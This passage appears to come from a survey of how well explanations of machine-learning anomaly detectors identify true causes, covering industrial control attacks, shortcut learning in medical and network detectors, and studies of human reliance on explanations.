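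A developer looking for flaws in a detector needs faithful explanations, while an engineer looking for a broken valve needs correct ones.

### Attacks on water plants with a known target

Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, ran a large test of whether explanations identify the true cause of an alarm in industrial control systems. These systems use sensors to measure a plant's process and actuators, such as valves and pumps, to change it. Two of the datasets come from water treatment and distribution systems in Singapore, whose operators tampered with chosen components and recorded which components they changed and when. The 47 attacks in these two datasets contain 67 separate manipulations. Fung and colleagues added 89 more by tampering with one component at a time in a simulated chemical plant.

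Earlier tests were much smaller. Kravchik and Shabtai tested ten of the 32 attacks in their dataset and traced eight to the right component. Hwang and Lee tested only two attacks.

Fung and colleagues tested five detectors, none of which learns from labelled attacks. Three are neural networks that forecast the next reading of every component from the previous 50 time steps, and raise an alarm when the average squared error exceeds a threshold. One is a convolutional network, which detects short patterns over time, and the other two (GRU and LSTM) carry information forward from step to step. The remaining two detectors, AR and PASAD, are statistical methods that treat each component separately.

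The simplest way to explain an alarm from such a detector is to rank the components by how far each differed from the detector's prediction. Fung and colleagues compared this error ranking with eight attribution methods. The three most accurate in preliminary trials were SHAP, saliency maps and LEMNA. A saliency map uses the gradient of the error with respect to each input, and LEMNA fits a mixture of simple models to the detector's behaviour around one case.

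Fung and colleagues measured success by the average rank of the manipulated component. For each attack, they divided that component's place in the ranking by the number of components, then averaged the results over all attacks. In a plant with 50 components, fifth place counts as 0.10. Lower is better, and a random order would average about 0.5. The table gives the results of the error ranking at the moment of the alarm.

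| Detector | Manipulations detected (of 156) | Right component ranked first | Right component in top ten | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 47% | 0.304 |
| Convolutional network | 103 | 39% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 66% | 0.171 |

The top-ranked component was the right one for at most 39% of detected attacks. Even an engineer who checked ten components would miss the manipulated one more than a quarter of the time. AR and PASAD detected the most attacks, at looser thresholds, but gave the worst rankings. Fung and colleagues think their rankings were worst because a method that treats components separately cannot tell a component that an attacker has changed from one that is reacting to the change.

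The attribution methods did even worse than the error ranking. For the convolutional network, the average rank was 0.187 with the error ranking, 0.224 with SHAP, 0.246 with LEMNA and 0.257 with saliency maps. In the preliminary trials, however, saliency maps and LEMNA had done better than the error ranking for every neural network and dataset. In those trials, Fung and colleagues altered one input artificially and left everything else exactly as the detector predicted, whereas in a working plant other components respond to the change.

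### How an attack spreads before the alarm

One of the attacks on the treatment plant shows how this misleads an explanation. The attacker raises the reading of AIT504, a chemical sensor, to a false value of 16. The control system then shuts down reverse osmosis, the stage that purifies water by forcing it through a membrane. At first only AIT504 departs from its forecast, and its error is too small to push the average error over the GRU detector's threshold. As the plant reacts to the shutdown, other readings depart from their forecasts too, and the average crosses the threshold more than 100 seconds after the attack began.

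By the time the alarm goes off, many components look abnormal, although the attacker has tampered with only one. The detector's input covers only the last 50 seconds, and the plant was already reacting before then. An explanation that named the reacting components would be faithful, because their errors did help set off the alarm, but it would send the engineer to the wrong part of the plant.

An explanation can also be poor when the alarm comes soon after the attack starts, because much of the input then dates from before the attack. The table shows the average rank for the convolutional network, grouped by the time from the start of the attack to the alarm.

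| Time to alarm | Attacks | Error ranking | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 time steps | 52 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.279 | 0.388 |
| 50 to 99 | 10 | 0.228 | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.122 |
| 100 or more | 41 | 0.095 | 0.225 | 0.182 | 0.096 |

Every method gave its worst explanations for early alarms. Saliency maps and SHAP were less accurate on very late alarms, like the one in the AIT504 attack, than on alarms in the middle group, but LEMNA and the error ranking did well on very late alarms. The middle group has only ten attacks, so its figures are rough. The result for early alarms is more reliable, and it is also a bigger problem because early alarms are the most useful to a plant.

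Fung and colleagues then gave the attribution methods an input that began exactly when the attack did. LEMNA's average rank for the convolutional network improved from 0.246 to 0.112, and LEMNA became the most accurate method for all three neural networks. But operators do not know when an attack began, so Fung and colleagues suggest using attributions in later investigations, when an engineer can try different starting points on recorded data.

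Such an investigation might not need an alarm. When the input started at the right time, LEMNA was as accurate for attacks that the convolutional network had missed (0.106) as for those it had detected. The error ranking was about twice as bad for missed attacks as for detected ones, which makes sense because an attack that causes large errors would have set off the alarm.

### Which attacks are hardest to trace

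On/off actuators, such as a valve that is either open or shut, were the hardest components to identify. Even when the input started at the right time, LEMNA's average rank for the convolutional network was 0.291 for these, compared with 0.085 for sensors and 0.034 for actuators with a continuous range. Fung and colleagues suspect that the methods fail because they treat the codes for "on" and "off" as points on a continuous scale.

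Small manipulations were harder to trace than large ones. Attacks on several components at once were also harder to trace, raising LEMNA's average rank from 0.070 to 0.252. An attacker can also make tracing harder by changing a sensor's reading gradually instead of all at once. When Fung and colleagues simulated this in five cases, the convolutional network's alarm came after 1,232 seconds on average instead of 200, and LEMNA's average rank rose from 0.117 to 0.551, no better than a random order. Five cases are very few, but they give reason to doubt that averages over past attacks would hold against an attacker who knows how the explanations work.

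The error ranking was relatively good at identifying sensors, and the attribution methods at identifying continuous actuators, so Fung and colleagues averaged the scores from the forecast errors, saliency maps and LEMNA, giving saliency maps and LEMNA more weight for actuators. The combination beat each method alone at most of the times they tried, even when they measured time from the alarm instead of the unknown start of the attack. It did best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. They compared weights on the same attacks they used to measure accuracy, so the gain may be smaller on new attacks.

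### What this means for supervised detectors

The figures do not apply to supervised detectors, because Fung and colleagues explained forecast errors, which supervised detectors do not produce. But engineers use the same attribution methods for both kinds of detector, and the effects of an attack spread through the plant regardless of how the detector was trained.

Labels may make the problem worse. Someone preparing training data for a supervised detector would probably label the whole period of the AIT504 attack as "attack", including the reverse osmosis shutdown and everything that followed. The shutdown could predict that label better than one chemical reading, in which case a faithful attribution would point to the shutdown.

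Training a detector on labels that name the attacked component would avoid this, but Fung and colleagues consider it infeasible to collect enough varied examples for a large plant. The detector could also miss new kinds of attack, as the detectors Kus and colleagues tested on a gas pipeline often did.

### Early tests on security classifiers

An influential early comparison on supervised detectors mostly measured properties other than whether explanations find the true cause of an alarm. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) rebuilt four neural networks from earlier papers. Two detect malicious Android apps, one detects malicious PDF files and one finds vulnerabilities in source code. The team applied six explanation methods to these networks and judged the methods by six criteria.

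| Criterion | What it requires of an explanation method |
|---|---|
| Descriptive accuracy | It identifies the features that the prediction depends on |
| Sparsity | It picks out few enough features for an analyst to check |
| Completeness | It gives a usable explanation for every input |
| Stability | It gives the same explanation when run again |
| Robustness | An attacker cannot easily manipulate it |
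| Efficiency | It finishes in a reasonable time |

Sparsity matters more in security than in image recognition because an analyst can take in a whole picture at once but not a list of thousands of features. Completeness and robustness matter because an attacker may design a file that breaks or misleads the explanation method as well as the detector.

None of these criteria requires the explanation to find what makes an app malicious. Descriptive accuracy comes closest, but it measures how faithful the explanation is to the detector. A method could satisfy all six criteria and still direct the analyst to a harmless feature if the detector relied on that feature. Warnecke and colleagues found that features unrelated to security strongly influenced the predictions in all four tasks.

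The methods also disagreed with one another. For one piece of source code, LRP, which passes the score backwards through the network layer by layer, counted two variables as evidence for the network's prediction. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs for altered versions of the input, counted the same two as evidence against it. An analyst who saw only one of these explanations would not see the conflict.

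Warnecke and colleagues concluded that LRP and integrated gradients met the criteria best. Fung and colleagues drew on the sparsity and completeness criteria for their average rank, and also used the known cause of an alarm, which the earlier comparison lacked. In their preliminary trials, integrated gradients did no better than plain saliency maps. They suggest that this is because the method compares an alarm with a baseline of ordinary readings, and no single set of readings represents a plant's normal behaviour. The best method for malware may therefore not be the best for a pumping station.

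### Heat maps against outlines

In tests on images, an expert has usually outlined the known cause. *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists' outlines of abnormalities. It also had other radiologists mark the same images, because experts draw different outlines and even a perfect heat map could not match all of them. All seven methods located the abnormalities less accurately than these other radiologists. Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions whose activity in a late layer of the network raises the score, was generally the best of the seven. It fell furthest behind the radiologists on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes.

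Such comparisons commonly use two measures. The hit rate is the share of images in which the hottest point of the map lies inside the outline. Intersection over union is the area that the map and the outline share, divided by the total area they cover together. A blurred map can score low on the second measure even if it would lead a doctor to the right place. For example, a heat map that covers a whole tumour but has four times its area scores only 0.25.

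Later researchers have used the same outlines to test detectors with built-in explanations. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026) compares a network that processes patches of an X-ray separately with a standard network explained by Grad-CAM and two related methods. Both networks were trained on 223,414 X-rays with labels such as "fracture" but no outlines. Because neither was trained directly on location, the comparison is a fair test of whether the explanations find the right place, but not of whether they identify which feature there mattered.

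Work on product defects has tested both the faithfulness and the correctness of explanations. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained four supervised networks to recognise patterns of failed chips on semiconductor wafers. Two were convolutional networks with a balanced accuracy (the average detection rate across the nine classes) of about 90%. Grad-CAM's maps for one of these had nearly the same bright patch in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. This was hard to notice when the map was laid over the wafer, because the wafer's own pattern showed through.

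To test faithfulness, the team blanked out pixels from hottest to coolest on the heat map and recorded the network's confidence in its original answer. If the map is faithful, the average confidence over the whole process should be low, because the important pixels disappear first. The averages for the two convolutional networks were 0.486 and 0.544, compared with 0.498 and 0.508 when pixels were blanked in random order, so the heat maps were about as informative as chance. Both detectors were accurate, and neither their accuracy nor the look of the maps would have warned a factory that the explanations were useless.

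The team then trained similar networks on MVTec AD, whose images of defective products come with outlines of the defects. When each network used the explanation method best suited to its design, the intersection over union between its map and the outlines ranged from 0.10 to 0.24. The highest score came from a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how much attention to give each one. But its map was the least faithful of the four to the detector, with an average confidence of 0.770 as pixels were removed, compared with 0.413 for the most faithful map, which had an overlap of only 0.133.

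This result comes from one training run per network, and faithfulness scores depend heavily on how the tester removes the evidence. On the wafers, the transformer's map was the most faithful of the four when the team blanked out pixels (0.221) but one of the two least faithful when they blurred them (0.693). Jia, Zhao and Li recommend reporting how the pixels were removed alongside any faithfulness score. Otherwise, a supplier could choose whichever method gave its product the best score.

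Outlines are also a poor test when the defect is something missing. If a bag of screws has too few nuts, the nuts it does contain are normal, so there is no faulty object to outline. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* describes a detector, built without labelled defects, that counts parts and reports a mismatch, such as no labels where there should be two. An inspector can check this quickly. But the explanation is wrong if the count is wrong, and many small, similar parts are hard to count. For faults in the number or arrangement of parts, the detector's AUC was 0.99 on breakfast boxes but 0.77 on bags of screws.

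### Tracing a money-laundering ring

In a transaction network, the cause of an alarm can be a whole group of transfers. In *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026) trained supervised detectors on about five million simulated bank transfers, 0.1% of them illicit. The simulation recorded which transfers belonged to the same laundering ring, such as a chain of payments that returns to its starting point. A good explanation of one illicit transfer should highlight the rest of its ring.

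The team tested two explanation methods on 35 illicit transfers, five from each of seven patterns. GNNExplainer searches for a small set of transfers that is enough to reproduce the detector's output. The other method uses the network's attention weights, which set how much each neighbouring transfer counts. For the best detector, the overlap between the highlighted transfers and the ring (transfers in both, divided by transfers in either) averaged 21.4% with GNNExplainer, 10.5% with attention weights and 1.0% for a random choice.

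GNNExplainer did much better than chance, but an investigator would still waste a lot of time, because on average across the seven patterns about 31% of the transfers it highlighted belonged to the ring. The test was also lenient, because it counted only the parts of a ring within the detector's reach of three steps from the transfer being explained. In one layered pattern, about three-quarters of the ring lay beyond that reach, and the overlap with the part within reach was 4%. An eighth pattern had no parts within reach in any of the sampled cases, so the averages exclude it.

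This measure assesses correctness, although Shahbazi and colleagues call it faithfulness. They applied GNNExplainer to three detectors, and its average overlap was about 12% for the least accurate, 14% for the next and 21% for the most accurate. A likely reason for the increase is that the better detectors made more use of the ring, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of the weakest detector would have missed much of it.

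The low score for attention weights matters because designers often present them as a built-in explanation. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of another industrial detector argue that attention weights learned only from data need not match physical causes. The laundering results mostly support this, although attention weights did better than GNNExplainer on one of the seven patterns.

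*Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (Nekka, Seba and colleagues, 2026) studied a detector that examines five successive periods to find unusual links in a network of messages. The study tested only faithfulness. Each explanation method named the period that mattered most, and the researchers compared how much the detector's confidence fell without that period and without a randomly chosen one. A ratio of 1 between the two falls means the method did no better than chance.

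A simple gradient-based method scored 1.84, and the team's own method scored 1.60. The slowest method, which ran a separate search for each alarm, scored 0.84, although it was best at identifying which links mattered. A method that correctly shows where the evidence lies can therefore still mislead about when it appeared.

Before running these tests, Nekka and colleagues found an error in the detector's published code that mixed up the order of the data. As a result, the detector's third step, for example, did not correspond to the third period. Even if an explanation of the uncorrected detector had identified the decisive step correctly, an analyst who looked up the messages from the period with the same number would have read the wrong ones.

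## Audits that found detectors relying on the wrong signals

A detector can use the wrong evidence and still pass its developer's tests if the test data contain the same evidence. The weapon detector that learned to recognise grey trays would pass because every gun in the company's held-back test scans would also be in a grey tray. The tray is a shortcut, a signal that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting link to the condition. The need to find shortcuts before a detector goes into use is the strongest practical argument for being able to inspect it.

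### Why ordinary testing misses a shortcut

Developers usually split one collection of data at random into training and test cases. Results on the test cases show whether the detector has merely memorised its training cases, but any quirk of the collection ends up in both parts.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested pneumonia detectors on 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. The preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), reports that networks trained and tested at a single hospital system had AUCs of 0.750 and 0.802. A network trained and tested on data from both systems scored 0.931, but only 0.815 at the third system. Pooling the data seemed to make the task much easier because pneumonia was far more common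 in one system than in the other. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by how common pneumonia was at their hospital scored 0.861.

A short formula shows how this happens. Suppose a share a of the positive cases and a share b of the negative cases come from the hospital with more pneumonia. A detector that recognises only the hospital then has

AUC = ½ + (a − b)/2

A detector that only identifies whether a case came from a particular hospital has an AUC of 0.85 if 90% of positive cases and 20% of negative cases come from that hospital. If all the positive cases come from one hospital and all the negative cases from another, the AUC is a perfect 1, even though the detector uses no information about the disease.

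### COVID-19 detectors that read the labels on X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams trained detectors on data very close to that extreme. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks learned. They used two datasets, one modelled on those in the published papers and another meant to be safer because all its images came from one region.

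| | Source of negative images | Source of positive images |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 112,120 images from one US hospital | 408 images from journal figures and websites |
| Dataset II | 96,270 images from one hospital in Valencia, Spain | 1,596 images from several hospitals in the same region |

DeGrave and colleagues tested networks trained on two datasets. Each network had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from its own dataset, but the AUCs fell to 0.70 and 0.76 when each was tested on the other dataset. Training on the second dataset did little more to prevent this drop than training on the first.

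The team also tested other explanations for the drop in accuracy. A smaller network and a logistic regression lost as much accuracy at the new hospitals, which suggests that model complexity was not the cause. (The logistic regression used 1,024 features computed by another network, so people could not have interpreted it like the machine-fault example.) The team also considered whether the positive images from journals might have shown more obvious disease, but the drop persisted when they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

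These tests revealed a problem but not its cause. The team then made saliency maps with a method that extends integrated gradients. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but they also often highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. Radiologists do not normally look for COVID-19 in any of these places, but the style of the letters and the height of the patients' shoulders differed between the collections.

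As a second kind of explanation, the team trained networks to make negative X-rays look as if they came from the positive collection, and vice versa. The networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed letters and altered the borders.

The impossibility theorems cover integrated gradients, so the highlighted letters suggested, but did not establish, that the network relied on them. The team confirmed that it did by editing images. In one test, they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's log-odds rose from −13.86 to −0.01, a change in the probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to one in two. The positive image's probability fell only from 99.99% to 98.7%, so the network had other evidence for that image. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had significantly smaller effects.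 Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image also raised the score, although the probability stayed below 1%.

The team found the failure by testing on data from the new hospitals, used the explanations to identify possible causes, and confirmed through the edits that the suspected signals changed the output. Without the explanations, the team would have had to guess which of the many differences between the collections to edit.

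DeGrave and colleagues also argue that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. In Dataset II, the X-ray beam entered from the front in 58.1% of images in the positive collection and 4.7% in the negative one. By the formula above, a detector that recognised only the beam's direction would have an AUC of 0.77. It would also seem to work at another hospital that tended to X-ray its COVID-19 patients from the front. The team therefore infers that only a minority of its networks' performance came from signs of disease, but it did not measure how much of the AUC at the new hospitals came from shortcuts.

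*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) found the same pattern in three detectors that other teams had published. All had AUCs above 0.93 on test images from COVIDx, the public dataset they were built on, and did clearly worse on outside data. A clinical review of 500 heat maps found that they commonly highlighted bones and soft tissue. Reviewing many maps matters because a detector may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and show clear problems only across many, as Janizek says in a 2021 article from the Allen School, the computer science school where DeGrave's team worked. DeGrave adds there that clinical use of these detectors was probably rare or nonexistent, so the team's audit exposed a danger more than an actual harm.

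### Approximating an attack detector with a small tree

Network data are harder to audit with heat maps because few people can spot what is odd in thousands of highlighted bits. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, instead wrote a program, Trustee, that builds a decision tree to imitate the whole detector.

1. It runs the black box on the training data and replaces the original labels with the black box's answers.
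2. It draws a random sample, typically 30% of the data, and splits it into a training part and a test part.
3. It trains a decision tree on the training part.
4. It finds the test cases on which the tree and the black box disagree, and adds extra copies of them to the data with the black box's answers. Later trees are then more likely to learn from them.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, typically 50 times, and keeps the tree that agrees best with the black box.
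6. It prunes this tree to the branches that handle the most cases, typically ten.
7. It repeats the whole procedure, typically ten times, and keeps the tree that agrees most often with the others.

Pruning is necessary because one of the full trees had 899 nodes. The last step guards against a tree whose shape is due to an unlucky sample.

The team applied Trustee to nPrintML, a detector that uses every bit in the headers of a connection's first five packets as a feature, for a total of 4,480 features. On CIC-IDS-2017, a popular public dataset of staged attacks, the detector had an F1 score of 0.999 out of 1. F1 combines precision and the detection rate. Trustee's decision tree matched the detector's outputs almost perfectly, and its top branches tested the packets' time-to-live field.

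The sender's operating system sets a packet's time-to-live (TTL) value, usually to 64 or 128, and each router along the way lowers it by one. The value has no inherent connection to whether a packet is malicious. But in this dataset, the attacks were launched from machines outside the network and the harmless traffic was recorded from machines inside it, so a detector could use TTL to tell them apart. TTL also separated one kind of attack from the rest, because that attack came from a Windows machine and most of the others came from Linux.

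Jacobs and colleagues then tested the detector on traffic from their own campus, using another intrusion detection system's alerts as labels. The average F1 score was 0.28, and the detector recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service attempts. The tree helped to identify one of several causes of this drop. The detector recognised port scans, in which an attacker looks for open entry points, by the absence of a second packet. Most scans on the campus network included a second packet, so the detector missed them.

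The team removed the time-to-live field and other prominent fields one after another, retraining each time, until only the bits for one set of optional settings remained, and the F1 score on the public dataset was still 0.990. An engineer who removed only the time-to-live field and saw the score stay high might think that the detector had learned to recognise attacks, when it had only found another shortcut.

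### When a tree matches every output but not the reasons

In another of Jacobs and colleagues' cases, a neural network used the first 784 bytes of each session to distinguish virtual private network (VPN) traffic from other traffic. Trustee produced a decision tree that used only three bytes and reproduced every one of the network's decisions on the test data. This case is a counterexample to the argument in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) that a decision tree mirrors a black box's computation as long as it approximates the black box well.

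The three bytes were plainly a shortcut. Most of the VPN recordings lacked a header that the other recordings had, so the same position held a protocol code in one group and part of a machine's address in the other. But when the team changed these bytes in the VPN sessions to resemble other traffic, the network's F1 score stayed at 0.955 because it could still tell the groups apart by other bytes in the headers. The score fell to 0.856 when the team altered 32 bytes and to 0.398 when they altered the first 128, which is about as well as random guessing would do.

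The tree therefore identified the kind of evidence the network used, but not the specific bytes it needed. This illustrates Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations, since the tree matched the network's outputs using different bytes. The tree was still useful because it led the auditors to check the headers, where they found the rest of the problem.

The tree's small size was also a warning. Jacobs and colleagues point out that when a few features can classify nearly all the data, either the detector has found a shortcut or the task is too simple to need machine learning. They consider interpretable models generally impractical for network security, but on these datasets a developer could have used a small tree from the start and seen the shortcut without an extraction program.

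### Faults in detectors trained without labels

Shortcuts predict labels, but Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* that detectors trained without labels rely on them too. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the questioner's posture.

One of their cases shows how a supervised detector can inherit such a fault. The model PubMedCLIP learned from medical images and their captions to represent similar images by similar numbers. The team trained a COVID-19 detector on top of it that had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. The detector classified every image from the US hospital correctly, but it raised a false alarm on ten of the 25 negative images (40%) from the collection of journal figures. An explanation method that traces the similarity between two images to pairs of regions showed that PubMedCLIP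 represented COVID-19 X-rays as similar because of the text written on them. This would explain the false alarms, because negative images in that collection carried text too.

A developer could have found the false alarms without an explanation method by scoring each collection separately. But separate scoring requires a record of where each image came from, and it would not have shown that the detector relied on the text.

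The team also examined anomaly detectors for manufactured goods. The simplest, D2Neighbors, compares a new image pixel by pixel with images of normal products and raises an alarm if even the most similar ones are too different. Its F1 score was 0.92 for five kinds of product. The explanations showed that most of the anomaly score came from the defect, but a noticeable part came from very fine detail in the background.

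The team tested this by switching to a better method of shrinking the images, which smooths away fine detail. The detector then rated every image as less anomalous, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%, although the image quality had improved. Slightly blurring the detector's input, so that it never used the fine detail, restored most of the lost performance. The table also covers PatchCore, a more sophisticated anomaly detector, and CLIP, a general image model on which the team built a classifier for kinds of truck. CLIP relied on text such as logos, so the team tested it by adding a logo to every image and repaired it by removing the parts of the model that responded most to text.

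| Model and measure | Before repair, original images | Before repair, changed images | After repair, original images | After repair, changed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors (F1) | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore (F1) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| CLIP, trucks (accuracy) | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.2% | 85.0% |

None of the repairs reduced accuracy on the original images. This is the best evidence in these audits that explanations can improve a detector, because they showed the engineers what to remove. A factory that saw only an increase in missed defects might have lowered the alarm threshold, which could have caught some of them without removing the cause. However, the team tested each repair against the same change that had exposed the fault, so a different change may expose other faults.

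Jacobs and colleagues found a comparable weakness in Kitsune, an unsupervised detector of network attacks. Based on their tree, Kitsune seemed to recognise one attack mainly by the number of packets per minute. When they spaced out the attack's packets, Kitsune's anomaly scores fell into the range of normal traffic. An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), reports that every anomaly detector it examined sometimes used the wrong evidence, each in its own way. It also reports that combining several detectors reduced the problem.

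### When the auditor does not know what to look for

In all these audits, experts already suspected a problem or knew the data well enough to recognise one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help an auditor who has no suspicion. They planted three spurious signals: a striped pattern, a blurred background, and a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of the youngest children in a dataset for estimating bone age. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched its answer to the matching class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

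When the tag was in the image, the faulty network's heat maps highlighted it. Maps from four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for visual similarity to a perfect map of the tag, where 1 means identical. Maps of the sound network, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. An auditor who sees a highlighted tag therefore cannot conclude that the network relies on it, which is why the editing tests by DeGrave and colleagues were important. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, because a blur is not an object that a map can pick out.

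Adebayo and colleagues then looked at images without the tag, as an auditor might by chance. They conclude that the maps gave no sign of the fault, but for three of the four methods, the maps of the faulty and sound networks had similarities between 0.35 and 0.39, which counts as weak on the scale they use, so the maps did differ. However, an auditor normally has no sound copy of the network for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a different way to measure how well explanations reveal unknown shortcuts and argues that some explanations may be effective.

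The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median answers for the faulty classifier.

| Explanation | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
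| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Tests of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people somewhat more doubtful of the classifier, but only one group rejected it. That group knew there might be a shortcut and had a method that measures how much the classifier depends on a concept the user names, such as "stripes". The method can only test concepts that someone has thought of.

These results are compatible with the COVID-19 audit. DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to expect a shortcut, the letters were visible in the X-rays, and they looked at many images. A hospital that looks at only a few heat maps before buying a detector has none of these advantages.

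### Which checks find which faults

Several simpler checks need no explanation of the detector, and each catches some faults that the others miss.

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test at a new site | Shortcuts that exist only at the original site | Shortcuts that also work at the new site, and the cause of any drop |
| Score each data source separately | Accuracy that depends on the source | Shortcuts that all the sources share |
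| Remove or alter a suspect signal | Whether that signal affects the output or the score | Signals nobody suspects, and substitutes for the one removed |
| Test the data for a known kind of shortcut | A shortcut that a detector could learn, before anyone trains one | Other kinds of shortcut |
| Explain the detector's outputs | Suspects that nobody had thought of, if they are visible | Invisible signals such as blur |

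Testing a detector at a new hospital is not enough to show whether it relies on the wrong signals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a patient who already has a drain. A detector can learn to find the drain. This would work at almost any hospital, but the detector would be least reliable for untreated patients, who need it most. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance dropped on two large public datasets when the researchers left out images with drains. The test required someone who knew that drains might matter and a record of which images contained one, but no explanation of the detector.

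Checks on the data can come even earlier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that can use only one kind of signal, such as the sharpness or contrast of an image. If such a model can separate positive from negative cases, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, but neither in three datasets compiled by medical professionals. One of those three was BIMCV. DeGrave and colleagues had combined part of it with negative images from elsewhere, so a dataset that passes this check can still become unsafe when a developer adds data from another source.

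Testing a detector at a new site is still the most informative single check for a hospital. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six studies published between 2022 and 2025, several of which found only small drops in performance. The AUC of a COVID-19 detector for CT scans fell from 0.91 to 0.90, and that of a prostate cancer detector from 0.95 to 0.91. A detector of multiple sclerosis lesions had an AUC of 0.836 on outside data, which rose to 0.933 when its developers added artificially generated images to the training data. They did not identify a shortcut first, so better training data can sometimes substitute for an audit.

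Auditors have also started to repair test data. *MedQA-MM* (2026) examines six sets of multiple-choice questions about medical images, which developers use to measure how well AI models interpret such images. One check withholds the image. If a model still answers correctly more often than chance, the wording must reveal the answer. The researchers made small edits to the questions where they could keep the medical meaning, compared results on the original and edited versions, and discarded unsafe repairs. They call the resulting set "shortcut-mitigated under the tested probes, not shortcut-free".

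## Experiments on how explanations change people's decisions

Researchers study how explanations affect decisions by showing people a detector's output with different explanations, or with none, and counting their correct decisions. The experiments address the situation of someone like a nurse who gets an explanation with an alarm. The nurse has one case, little time and usually no way to test the model, whereas the team that audited the COVID-19 detectors could study many heat maps and edit X-rays to test its suspicions.

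### What a fair test needs

To measure what an explanation adds, an experiment needs a comparison group that sees the detector's output without the explanation. Otherwise, any improvement could come from the output alone. The experiment should also include cases where the detector is wrong and report those results separately, because an explanation that makes people accept every output will seem helpful if the detector is usually right. Participants should be people who do the job being studied, since people without that experience have less knowledge to help them recognize a wrong answer.

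Accepting a detector's output when it is wrong is overreliance, and an average can hide it. Suppose a detector is right in a share c of cases. People follow it in a share A of the cases where it is right, and overrule it in a share R of the cases where it is wrong. For a yes-or-no decision,

accuracy = cA + (1 − c)R

Suppose an explanation raises A from 90% to 95% but lowers R from 60% to 40%. If the detector is right 90% of the time, the person's accuracy rises from 87% to 89.5%. If it is right half the time, their accuracy falls from 75% to 67.5%. In the network example, only about 1% of alarms are correct, so the accuracy of an analyst who sees only the alarms would fall from about 60% to about 41%. Real analysts would grow more sceptical after a few hours of false alarms, so A and R would change. Even so, a persuasive explanation looks better in an experiment where the detector is usually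 right than it would in a queue of mostly false alarms.

Few experiments measure how explanations change people's decisions. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported an improvement. Only six explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the model had misclassified. Two of these six had positive results, two had negative results, one had mixed results and one found no effect. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias.

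Some researchers leave out wrong advice to keep a study short. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* includes only cases with correct advice, and acknowledges that wrong advice could impair people's performance. A stricter design adds fake explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the contributions among the features in ten cases and showed doctors the result without telling them it had been altered. If doctors respond the same way to shuffled and real explanations, they are reacting to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

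### Separating the explanation from the answer

Barnett and colleagues tested their EEG detector on eight medical professionals, none of them EEG experts. Each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the system's help and once without. They were randomly assigned to start with or without help. Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it. They recognised 45% of the seizures without help and 65% with it.

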